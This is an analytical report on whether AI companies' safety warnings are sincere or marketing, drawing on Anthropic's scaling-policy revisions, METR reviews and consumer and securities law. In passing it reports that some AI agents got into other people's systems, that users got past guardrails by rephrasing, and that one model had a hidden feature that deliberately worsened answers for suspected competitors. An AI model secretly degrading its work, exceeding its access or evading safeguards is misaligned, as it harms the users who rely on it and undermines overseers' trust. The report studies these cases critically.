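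None of these companies collapsed after an outside test, even when the results were bad. Their survival is limited evidence that customers forgive false claims, because a business that depends on Oracle's database or a teenager whose friends are all on Instagram cannot easily leave. Most of the measurable costs came from courts and regulators, years after the claims. These costs were small for Zoom, while Meta's depend on the appeals.

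The tests also did less damage to a company's reputation when they showed that an attack was difficult. Hobbs needed 51 hours and the FBI spent $900,000, which proved that determined experts could get in but also suggested that ordinary thieves could not. The Instagram tests were not reassuring in this way, because leaving out a space takes no skill. An AI developer's reputation could likewise hold up fairly well if its guardrails fail only after thousands of hours of expert work, but probably not if users can get past them by rephrasing a question.

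Outsiders can test a released model's guardrails, as Litchfield tested Oracle's database. Claims about what happens on a developer's own servers, such as whether it monitors its agents or who can read customers' conversations, are more like Zoom's claim about its keys. Customers may rely on a false claim of this kind for years before anyone finds out.

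## Whether a commercial motive discredits a warning

The American government accused Apple of resisting the FBI to protect its brand. Even if that was true, it did not settle whether the law required Apple to unlock the phone. People who suspect that an AI company's warning is good for business may make a similar mistake and conclude that the company doesn't mean it, or that the danger isn't real.

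### Three inferences

Spelled out, the reasoning has three steps:

1. The company gains from the warning, so it gives the warning in order to gain.
2. It gives the warning in order to gain, so it doesn't believe it.
3. It doesn't believe the warning, so the warning is false.

A commercial motive for giving a warning does not by itself show that the motive prompted the warning, that the speaker doesn't believe it, or that it is false. Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that the roof will leak next winter. The roofer would earn money from the repair, but might have said the same to a friend who was going to hire somebody else. A roofer who mentions the leak only to get the job may still believe in it. And a dishonest roofer who never went up to look could turn out to be right.

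Critics can support each step, but with different kinds of evidence. Internal plans, or warnings that appear before each fundraising round and stop afterwards, would help to show that a company issues warnings for gain. Private statements that contradict the public ones would help to show that the company does not believe its warnings. New Mexico used this method against Meta, comparing its public assurances with its staff's internal warnings. Critics of AI companies would need to find executives doing the reverse, alarming the public while reassuring one another. Only evidence about AI itself can show that a warning is false. For example, Anthropic's motives do not affect how the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos should be interpreted.

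Motive still matters when people cannot check a company's claim for themselves. A homeowner who learns that the roofer works on commission has good reason to get a second opinion, but the commission does not show that the roof is sound.

Critics of the warnings may have commercial motives too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups with their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated promoted the idea that AI safety is a "psyop". He accepts that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. If a commercial motive made a claim false, then "AI could kill everyone" and "AI could not kill everyone" would both be false whenever people with a commercial motive said them, which is impossible.

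### Experts without a stake

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) attacked the marketing theory in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He considers three versions, in which companies warn of danger to create hype, to distract from present harms or to capture regulators, and calls all three "clearly false". His first argument is that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside.

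His main evidence is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or more, and 10% is the bottom of the range that Amodei has given for AI destroying humanity. Most of the researchers (72%) wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

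The survey shows that concern is common among people who would gain nothing from a higher valuation of Anthropic. It doesn't show that they are "just as concerned" as company staff, because Alexander offers no comparable survey of staff. Researchers who worry about AI may also have been more willing to answer, and some of those who want more safety research could receive grants for it. Researchers who are good at building AI also aren't necessarily good at forecasting what it will do.

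Alexander also discusses the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers, and Yoshua Bengio began campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, the only one of the three who runs an AI company, worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried. Three people are too few to establish a pattern, but if the warnings were marketing, one might expect LeCun's to be the loudest. Swoboda and colleagues similarly point out that the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk included academics, politicians and philanthropists, many of whom do not share the executives' possible self-interest.

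All this makes it unlikely that companies invented the danger to sell AI, but it is much weaker evidence about why they publicise it. A company can quote sincere, independent experts while also selling a product, as a toothpaste company does when it quotes dentists on tooth decay.

### What the founders said before they had companies

Alexander's second argument is that the leaders now warning about AI gave the same warnings long before they had anything to sell. He cites a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate about AI safety strategy that included Dario Amodei. At the time, Amodei did not work in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In a 2017 podcast, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he described his fear of an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and his hope of persuading them to cooperate.

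Sam Altman also wrote in February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". These early statements are good evidence that the founders did not make up their fears to promote their products.

Alexander also quotes the *New Yorker* on Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei hired at OpenAI. In 2017, Hedley presented executives with ideas for averting a catastrophic race, such as a coalition of AI labs working with an international body. He recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If this one participant's recollection is accurate, Brockman saw Amodei's concern as a possible obstacle to business rather than a way to attract it. But Hedley was proposing cooperation with rivals, which would be harder to sell to investors than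 a warning.

A critic could accept everything Alexander says about the founders and reply that investors chose them. Suppose 100 people want to start AI companies, and 20 of them believe AI will transform the world or destroy it. Investors like big ambitions, so they fund half of those 20 but only a tenth of the other 80. Believers then make up ten of the 18 funded founders, or 56%, compared with 20% of the applicants. Companies could promote employees in the same way. This version of the marketing theory does not require anyone to lie or conspire, and old transcripts cannot refute it.

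This reply works only if investors favour founders who believe AI is dangerous, though, and not just those who believe it is powerful. Someone who expects AI to cure every disease and harm nobody should appeal to investors at least as much. LeCun evidently raised money without predicting catastrophe. A fair test would compare founders with similar records and equally ambitious plans, to see whether those who warned of danger raised more. Without such a comparison, the reply may be right but is unproven.

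### Whether the plot would make sense

Alexander's third argument is that these corporate plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Anthropic's experience gives him some support. Its warnings did not protect it from an order that took its best models offline, and may have encouraged the officials who issued that order.

But companies sometimes do foolish things in their marketing. Volvo rigged a test to advertise cars that really were relatively safe. So the fact that a plan would have been unwise is only weak evidence that nobody adopted it. The plan might also have seemed sensible at the time, since companies can't foresee every political reaction. Jacobin, introducing Seymour's essay, says that extinction warnings haven't hurt business. That may be too confident, because nobody knows how much the companies would have earned without the warnings, but the same uncertainty affects Alexander's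 claim.

Warnings might also benefit some companies more than others. A small laboratory needs attention and a reason for investors to believe that its work matters, while a company with a billion users has more to lose from frightening them. Altman's record would fit this pattern. In November 2023 he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction. He may have used fear only while it was useful. He may equally have changed his mind, or kept his opinion and taken advice from lawyers. His public statements alone are not enough to establish which explanation is right.

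Alexander therefore has a strong case against anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger. He is less convincing when he calls every version of the marketing theory false, because a company may publicise its leaders' sincere beliefs more readily when doing so benefits the company.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

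Coxon had a good answer to the charge that he was promoting Anthropic. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. Employees had to stay six months before they owned any of their shares, and he left after four. Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if the public came to see AI as more powerful. But he had also accused OpenAI of recklessness, and it seems unlikely that he would give up so much money for a small gain on his OpenAI shares.

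His sacrifice is strong evidence that he believes what he said, but not that Anthropic's own warnings are sincere, because the company did not make that sacrifice. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it do so.

Some people suspected that Anthropic had staged the resignation to get attention before its share sale. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt this. Companies about to sell shares normally control what their staff say, and the banks organising the sale would not have wanted these headlines. The article suggests a simpler explanation, that a company that recruits people who take extinction seriously will sometimes hire someone who acts on that belief.

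The headlines got worse the next day, when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", but considered the risk from current models low.

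The first of Hubinger's two main statements might help sales, because a buyer could take it as a sign of how powerful Anthropic's technology will become. The second makes the company look unprepared, which probably wouldn't attract customers, so it is better evidence that he was being candid.

Serazio also saw Coxon's warning as advertising, but his argument did not depend on anyone being dishonest. He wrote that the risks can be real, and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar share sale. This position is reasonable, but it gives up the inference that people with a commercial motive don't believe their own warnings, and the further inference that the warnings are therefore false. His argument shows that the warnings may help the companies, but not how dangerous AI is.

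### Whether believers would stop building

Another argument that AI companies don't believe their warnings is based on what they do. If Amodei thinks AI might kill everyone, why is he building it? In September he published an essay asking the industry to slow down, because within 6 to 12 months models "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". He suggested, among other things, that leading companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees and agree on limits to the pace of progress. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) called his proposals relatively toothless and saw no real sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development.

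People do not always act on their beliefs. Some smokers expect to die of smoking and still smoke. But there is also an argument that someone who believes AI is dangerous should keep building it. In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander says he would prefer a worldwide pause to SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). If nobody can arrange one, he argues, the companies that care about safety should stay ahead of those that don't. A company with a six-month lead could use those months to do safety research on its most advanced models, then release them just before its rivals caught up, whereas a company that had already quit would have no lead to use this way.

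Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He considered Alexander's plan basically the same as an openly domineering one from an American technology entrepreneur. The tone was very different, but both plans had the good side accelerate to reach powerful AI before the bad side did.

If Buterin is right, outsiders can learn little about a company's beliefs from watching it build AI, because a company that wanted only to win would build it too. The difference should show later, when a sincere company has to give up a lead that an ambitious one would keep. Anthropic's record so far is mixed. It removed its commitment to pause from its safety framework in February, but paused some evaluations in the summer after its models got into other people's systems.

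### How rarely other companies warn

If warning of AI's dangers helped to sell it, companies that sell AI should mention those dangers often. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined what the world's largest listed companies say about AI risks. It covered the 100 largest by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, using 539 documents that included an annual report from every company. A language model sorted the relevant passages into 24 types of risk, and people checked the results. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or mattered, even if it described no response.

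Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks. Saeri and colleagues estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 70%. They counted each of the 100 randomly sampled companies nine times, because it represented nine companies of similar rank. The published figures imply that about 65 of the sampled companies acknowledged no risks, which gives (32 + 9 × 65) / 1,000, or 61.7%.

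Most of these companies are banks, manufacturers, retailers and the like, which have no reason to make AI look powerful. The 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the 100 largest are a better test.

| Risk | Developers acknowledging it | All 100 largest companies |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 11 of 13 (85%) | 41% |
| AI misalignment, or acting against human goals | 2 of 13 (15%) | 2% |

The marketing theory would predict nearly the opposite. The developers usually admitted to discrimination, which doesn't make a model seem impressive, and rarely mentioned the danger that might make their models seem powerful. None of the 100 companies acknowledged the risk of racing to deploy AI at the expense of safety, which was Coxon's main complaint.

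However, the study leaves out the companies best known for their warnings. It includes only listed companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when Saeri and colleagues chose their sample in December 2025. The formal documents it examines also omit much of what executives say in interviews, and most came out before Mythos and the incidents of the summer. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, which is a reason to check the results. Others can do so because Saeri and colleagues have published their data and code.

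Technology executives have also often played down the danger of AI in interviews. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven in the *New Yorker* that year. All three had a commercial reason to reassure people, just as Amodei may have one to alarm them, and their companies have sold a great deal of AI. A company evidently doesn't need to frighten people to do well in this market, though doing so might still help a smaller one.

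### How much a warning reveals

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to measure what a warning reveals about the company behind it. Call a company sincere if it believes its product is dangerous, and strategic if it doesn't but will give a warning when that seems profitable. Suppose that before hearing anything, a reader thinks the two are equally likely. A sincere company has a 90% chance of giving a warning, and a strategic one has a 60% chance. After a warning, the probability that the company is sincere is

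(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

If 100 of 200 companies are sincere and 100 are strategic, and 90 of the sincere ones and 60 of the strategic ones would give warnings, then 60% of the 150 companies that give warnings are sincere. A warning therefore raises the probability that a company is sincere only from 50% to 60%, because strategic companies would often give one too.

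The result depends on the gap between the two chances. The table starts from even odds each time, and all its figures are invented.

| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if strategic | Probability that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a general warning | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Gives no warning | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Keeps building | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Admits that it has no plan | 30% | 5% | 86% |
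| Pauses for months while rivals continue | 20% | 1% | 95% |

Even a sincere company would rarely pause alone, so failing to pause is weak evidence of insincerity and lowers the probability that a company is sincere only to about 45%. Pausing is strong evidence of sincerity, because a strategic company would almost never do it. Warnings in a share prospectus should also count for more than those in a blog post. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to one that Anthropic added to its prospectus in November, about AI speeding up AI research.

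Saeri and colleagues' results suggest that 60% may be too high an estimate of the chance that a strategic company would issue a warning. If the chance were 15%, the share of listed developers that acknowledged misalignment, a warning would raise the probability that the company is sincere to 86%. But those developers include large companies such as Google and Meta, which had other products to protect. A start-up looking for its first investors might warn much more often.

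Repeated warnings are also weaker evidence of sincerity than they seem. If ten warnings were independent, each would multiply the odds of sincerity by 1.5, and together they would raise the probability to about 98%. But a company that has decided to present itself as worried will do so every time, so the tenth warning adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

All these figures concern what a company believes, not whether it is right. A belief that AI is dangerous is evidence of danger only to the extent that people are more likely to hold it if the danger is real. If Anthropic mostly hires people who were already afraid of AI, its staff would share that fear whether or not it was justified. Even certainty that all of them were sincere would then give a reader no reason to think AI dangerous beyond the evidence that first persuaded them.

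## How to judge a public safety claim

Almost every AI company says it takes safety seriously. A careless company can say this as easily as a careful one, so the statement doesn't help a customer tell them apart. A claim is informative when a careless company would have to give up too much to make it, or when outsiders would probably expose it if it were false.

### When an expensive act proves something

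In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a demanding act can reveal a quality that nobody can observe directly. His example was education. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but able people find it easier to earn a degree. If less able applicants would find a degree too demanding to be worth the higher wage, only able applicants will get one. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

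The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose a company earns 10 units of extra profit if customers believe it is careful. Some visible act costs a careful company *c* and would cost a careless one *k*. The act is a costly signal if

*c* < 10 < *k*.

If acting costs the careful company 4 and the careless one 15, the careful company gains 6 by acting and the careless one would lose 5, so only the careful company acts. If the costs are 4 and 6, the careful company gains 6 and the careless one gains 4, so both act. Customers then learn nothing, even though the two companies have spent 10 units in total.

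An expensive act is therefore evidence that a company is careful only if it would cost a careless company more. An advertising campaign usually wouldn't, but a promise of compensation can. Suppose a company promises to pay its customers 50 units after any serious accident. If a careful company has an 8% chance of an accident and a careless one 30%, the promise costs them 4 and 15 units on average. If the careless company's chance is only 12%, its average cost falls to 6 and it can afford the same promise. Doubling the compensation to 100 would raise the average costs to 8 and 12, and again only the careful company could afford the promise.

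The size of the reward matters too. If a company is about to sell shares, looking careful might be worth 20 units instead of 10, and even a careless company would then pay 15 to look careful. Anthropic's two-month delay in selling a model like Mythos to the public was probably expensive, but a careless company with the same model would have lost roughly the same sales by waiting, so the expense alone is weak evidence that Anthropic was careful.

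### When a false claim pays

Many claims cost almost nothing to make but could be expensive if they turned out to be false. Suppose a false claim brings in 10 units, and exposure would cost the company 50 in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If *p* is the chance of exposure, the expected penalty is 50*p*, so the lie is profitable on average when *p* is below 20%. If exposure also wipes out the original 10, the threshold drops to 10/60, or about 17%.

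A penalty of 200 would make the lie unprofitable at any chance of exposure above 5%. With a penalty below 10, the lie would be profitable even if exposure were certain.

A claim that anyone can test, such as one about a released model's resistance to jailbreaks, deserves more trust than one like Zoom's about encryption keys on its own servers, because a false one is easier to catch. Delay also weakens the penalty for a false claim, since an executive may have sold shares or changed jobs by the time it arrives.

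### Five questions to ask

A reader rarely knows the costs or the chance of exposure, but can usually find out something about the following.

1. **Is the claim specific?** "Our model is safe" can hardly be false. A useful claim names the harm, the version of the model and the test.
2. **Could it have come out badly?** A company that chose the test after seeing the results, or picked one that every capable model passes, took no risk. Ren and colleagues found that ordinary upgrades raise the scores on many safety benchmarks.
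3. **Who checked it, and with what access?** An outsider who read the company's own report knows much less than one who tested the model. It also matters who could change the outsider's text before publication.
4. **What did it cost?** The cost should be one that a careless company would have found harder to bear.
5. **Did the company keep its promise?** Answering this often means finding an old copy of the promise.

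The answers don't add up to a score. A claim that was easy to make but that outsiders have checked thoroughly is usually better than one that was hard to make but hasn't had such a check.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

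The claim is unusually specific and modest. The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. A customer who heard only that Moonshot had cut the model's hacking skills might wrongly conclude that the new model was worse at hacking than the old one.

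Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, so anyone with enough computing power can run the test on the finished model and compare the result with 81%. The 90.5% figure is harder to check, because an outsider would need a version trained with the missing material. People can also use the public weights to train the skill back in, but they can remove classifiers altogether, so changing what the model learns is one of the few protections a developer can build into a model it gives away.

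The removal is weak evidence of Moonshot's commitment to safety. Moonshot lost some appeal to security teams, but a careless developer would have lost about as much by removing the same material. The announcement also advertised Moonshot's capability, since it showed that the company could have released a model that scored 90.5%. Still, Moonshot had no obvious commercial reason to report a number that makes its own safeguard look fairly ineffective. Its next model will show whether this was a policy or a single decision.

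### The rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the first safety frameworks, in September 2023. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces what happened to the policy's best-known commitment. In the original version, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if models became more powerful than the safeguards could handle. Anthropic could also revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them.

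In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, which made it harder for outsiders to tell when a model had crossed one. The third version, dated February 24, 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic instead offered regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. It also recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry.

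Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI, a research organisation, largely agreed. It pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered its existing protections, and thought an honest statement was better than a commitment the company would not keep. But it warned that other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and might now abandon their commitments too.

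Kaplan's argument is a reasonable case for the new policy, but it also shows how little the old promise proved. In 2023 Anthropic, then worth about $4 billion, promised an expensive pause at an unknown date, with an escape clause. A company with no intention of pausing could have made the same promise. One of Anthropic's critics says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". If employees described it that way, many outsiders probably also thought it was firmer than it was. By this report's definition, that would make the promise safety-washing, even if everyone who wrote it was sincere.

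A prediction market on whether Anthropic would ever pause under the policy started at roughly a third and had fallen to about 2% by June 2026. The starting figure could reflect the chance that a pause would never become necessary, as well as doubt that the company would keep its word. The figure fell with each revision of the policy, so bettors evidently noticed the changes.

Anthropic withdrew its promise openly, which is better than ignoring it. Some of the replacements are also easier to check. Anthropic says it will publish risk reports every three to six months, and its reports for February and August 2026 met that schedule. Later revisions to the policy let the trust that can choose most of Anthropic's board demand outside review of the reports and approve the reviewers. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes further changes to the policy, among them new thresholds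 for biological weapons and for automating AI research. Readers therefore have to check whether a threshold has changed before they can judge whether a model has crossed it.

Anthropic can still pause without having promised to. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records that on November 30 a British MP, David Reed, asked the government about Anthropic's decision to "pause the release of its next frontier AI model". The minister's answer neither confirmed nor described the decision. An actual pause would be much better evidence than the old promise, if the model was ready to sell. But a company that delays a release can keep using the model internally and training its successor, and the 2023 policy was about training.

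### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's safety claims several times in 2026, on very different terms.

In May, METR (2026) examined the claims about AI speeding up AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. A reviewer that publishes such criticism is more believable when it later agrees with the company.

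METR (2026) also assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release, and Anthropic included METR's summary in the model's system card. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their own work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The assessment METR published on November 5 was much more thorough.

| METR's work | What METR had to go on | Anthropic's power over the text |
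|---|---|---|
| September, on Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Could review and edit it |
| October, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| November, on the speed of AI research | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did |

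A company could truthfully call any of the three an outside review. The October review could catch a weak argument in Anthropic's report, but it could hardly catch a false statement of fact. Even in November, METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

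METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and to say whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

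The redactions matter because the public evidence is inconclusive. METR's estimates from benchmark scores ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on its assumptions. A reader who wants a narrower answer has to trust METR's reading of the redacted material.

The access did expose one misleading statement. In its public risk report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's wording may have been literally true, but most people would have pictured a speedup well short of double.

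METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In its amended share filing of November 10, Anthropic said that it had now met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

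These findings don't fit the argument that danger sells, at least for August, because a company trying to profit from alarm would have rounded 1.97 up. But METR's November report was not necessarily bad for Anthropic. It came out 13 days before the company priced its shares, and investors may well have liked to hear that its research was going twice as fast. The same result can alarm people who worry about safety and please investors, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic took a commercial risk by giving METR access.

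A committee of the British House of Commons has since asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4 titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, responded the same day in a reply with the same title, which asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety.

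Anthropic has a reasonable case for secrecy, because a method that speeds up AI research could also speed up a less careful rival. That risk justifies keeping the evidence from competitors, but is a reason to withhold it from the committee in Byrne's request only if the committee might leak it.

### What American law forbids

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices. The commission presumes that safety claims matter to buyers, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

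Companies must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. A developer that advertised an untested filter as blocking 99% of attacks would break this rule even if a later test confirmed the figure. Vague praise is harder to punish, since courts assume that reasonable people ignore boasts such as "the world's most trusted AI". The law therefore gives companies a reason to be vague, even though specific claims are more useful to readers.

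The test resembles the definition of safety-washing used here, and it applies to more than false reassurance. A company that invented a danger to make its product seem powerful could also be liable if customers paid more because of it. But the penalties are often small. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder to recover customers' money.

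California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a false claim were worth $10 million to a company, a single $1 million penalty would not deter it even if exposure were certain, though the company would also have to consider its reputation.

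Investors have stronger protection. A company that knowingly or recklessly makes a materially false statement can be liable to people who traded its shares and lost money as a result. For a registration statement such as Anthropic's S-1, investors who bought the shares don't have to show that the company knew the statement was false. False or incomplete annual reports can also lead to criminal charges, and American regulators have fined companies for exaggerating their use of AI (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*).

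A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over a warning that security problems could harm its business, when it already knew of one that had exposed users' data. An AI developer that says its agents "may" get into other people's systems faces the same risk if the agents have already done so.

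Securities law protects investors, not the public, so a company doesn't have to tell investors about a harm that is unlikely to cost it anything. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors. In half the cases, the company didn't disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news.

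### Recent cases

Several recent cases concern AI companies' claims about safety or closely related qualities, though most of these companies are much smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Company | Claim in dispute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias, and a photograph could not fool it | FTC order, final in January 2025 |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | FTC order, final in August 2025 |
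| Character.AI | Its chatbots were safe for children | Kentucky sued in January 2026; an allegation, not a finding |
| OpenAI | It had followed its safety framework when releasing GPT-5.3-Codex | Complaint by a watchdog group in February 2026; OpenAI denied any breach |

Specific claims are easier to disprove, and the Workado case is the simplest example. Workado claimed that its detector was 98% accurate, so the FTC needed only a measured accuracy to compare with that figure. The FTC said that an independent test had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, hardly better than a coin toss.

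The complaint against OpenAI shows how hard it is to enforce a safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement didn't apply. A company that writes its own rules can benefit from writing them unclearly. A watchdog can complain, but only the attorney general can bring a case under the relevant part of California's law.

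In September 2025, the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test chatbots that act as companions and what they tell parents about the risks. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

### How punishment can teach companies to say nothing

Punishing false claims can also discourage true ones. Environmental campaigners use the word "greenhushing" for keeping quiet about climate targets to avoid accusations of greenwashing. In a 2022 survey by the consultancy South Pole, about a quarter of the companies with science-based emissions targets did not plan to publicise them.

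In theory, customers can prevent this by assuming the worst of companies that say nothing. Suppose five companies have accident rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If none of them publishes its rate, customers assume an average of 3%, so the two safest companies gain by publishing theirs. Customers then assume that the other three average 4%, so the company with 3% publishes too. The one with 4% follows for the same reason, and only the most dangerous company stays silent.

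This works only if publishing has no downside for the company. Suppose that hostile headlines make any company that publishes look one percentage point worse than it is. The company with a rate of 1% then looks like 2% if it publishes, which is still better than the 3% that customers assume for any silent company. Once it has published, the silent companies average 3.5%, so the company with a rate of 2% also gains by publishing, because it looks like 3%. The remaining three average 4%. The best of them would look like 4% whether or not it published, so it has no reason to publish, and all three stay silent.

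Real customers probably punish silence less than this assumes. Reporters can write about 19 incidents that OpenAI disclosed, but not about incidents that another developer never looked for. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in their study. Silence can also be legally safer. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over a misleading half-truth but not over pure silence.

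Anthropic's 2026 publications provide two examples of how candour can harm a company. Constantin (2026) based the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* on the company's own August risk report. In that report, Anthropic disclosed the 11-month gap and downgraded a verdict it had reached in February. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of such reports but credited Anthropic with revealing alarming information that "it did not have to disclose". He rightly cautioned that this assumes the company was not leaving out the worst of it.

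The other example was a safeguard mentioned in the 319-page system card for Fable 5. The safeguard, "not visible to the user", would make the model give worse answers if it judged that someone was using it to develop a competing advanced model. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, researchers found the passage within hours, and one critic called it "secret sabotage". About a day later Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. The critics were right to object, because customers were paying for answers that the model might deliberately make worse. But they could object only because Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard, and a company that drew the wrong lesson would leave such a passage out next time.

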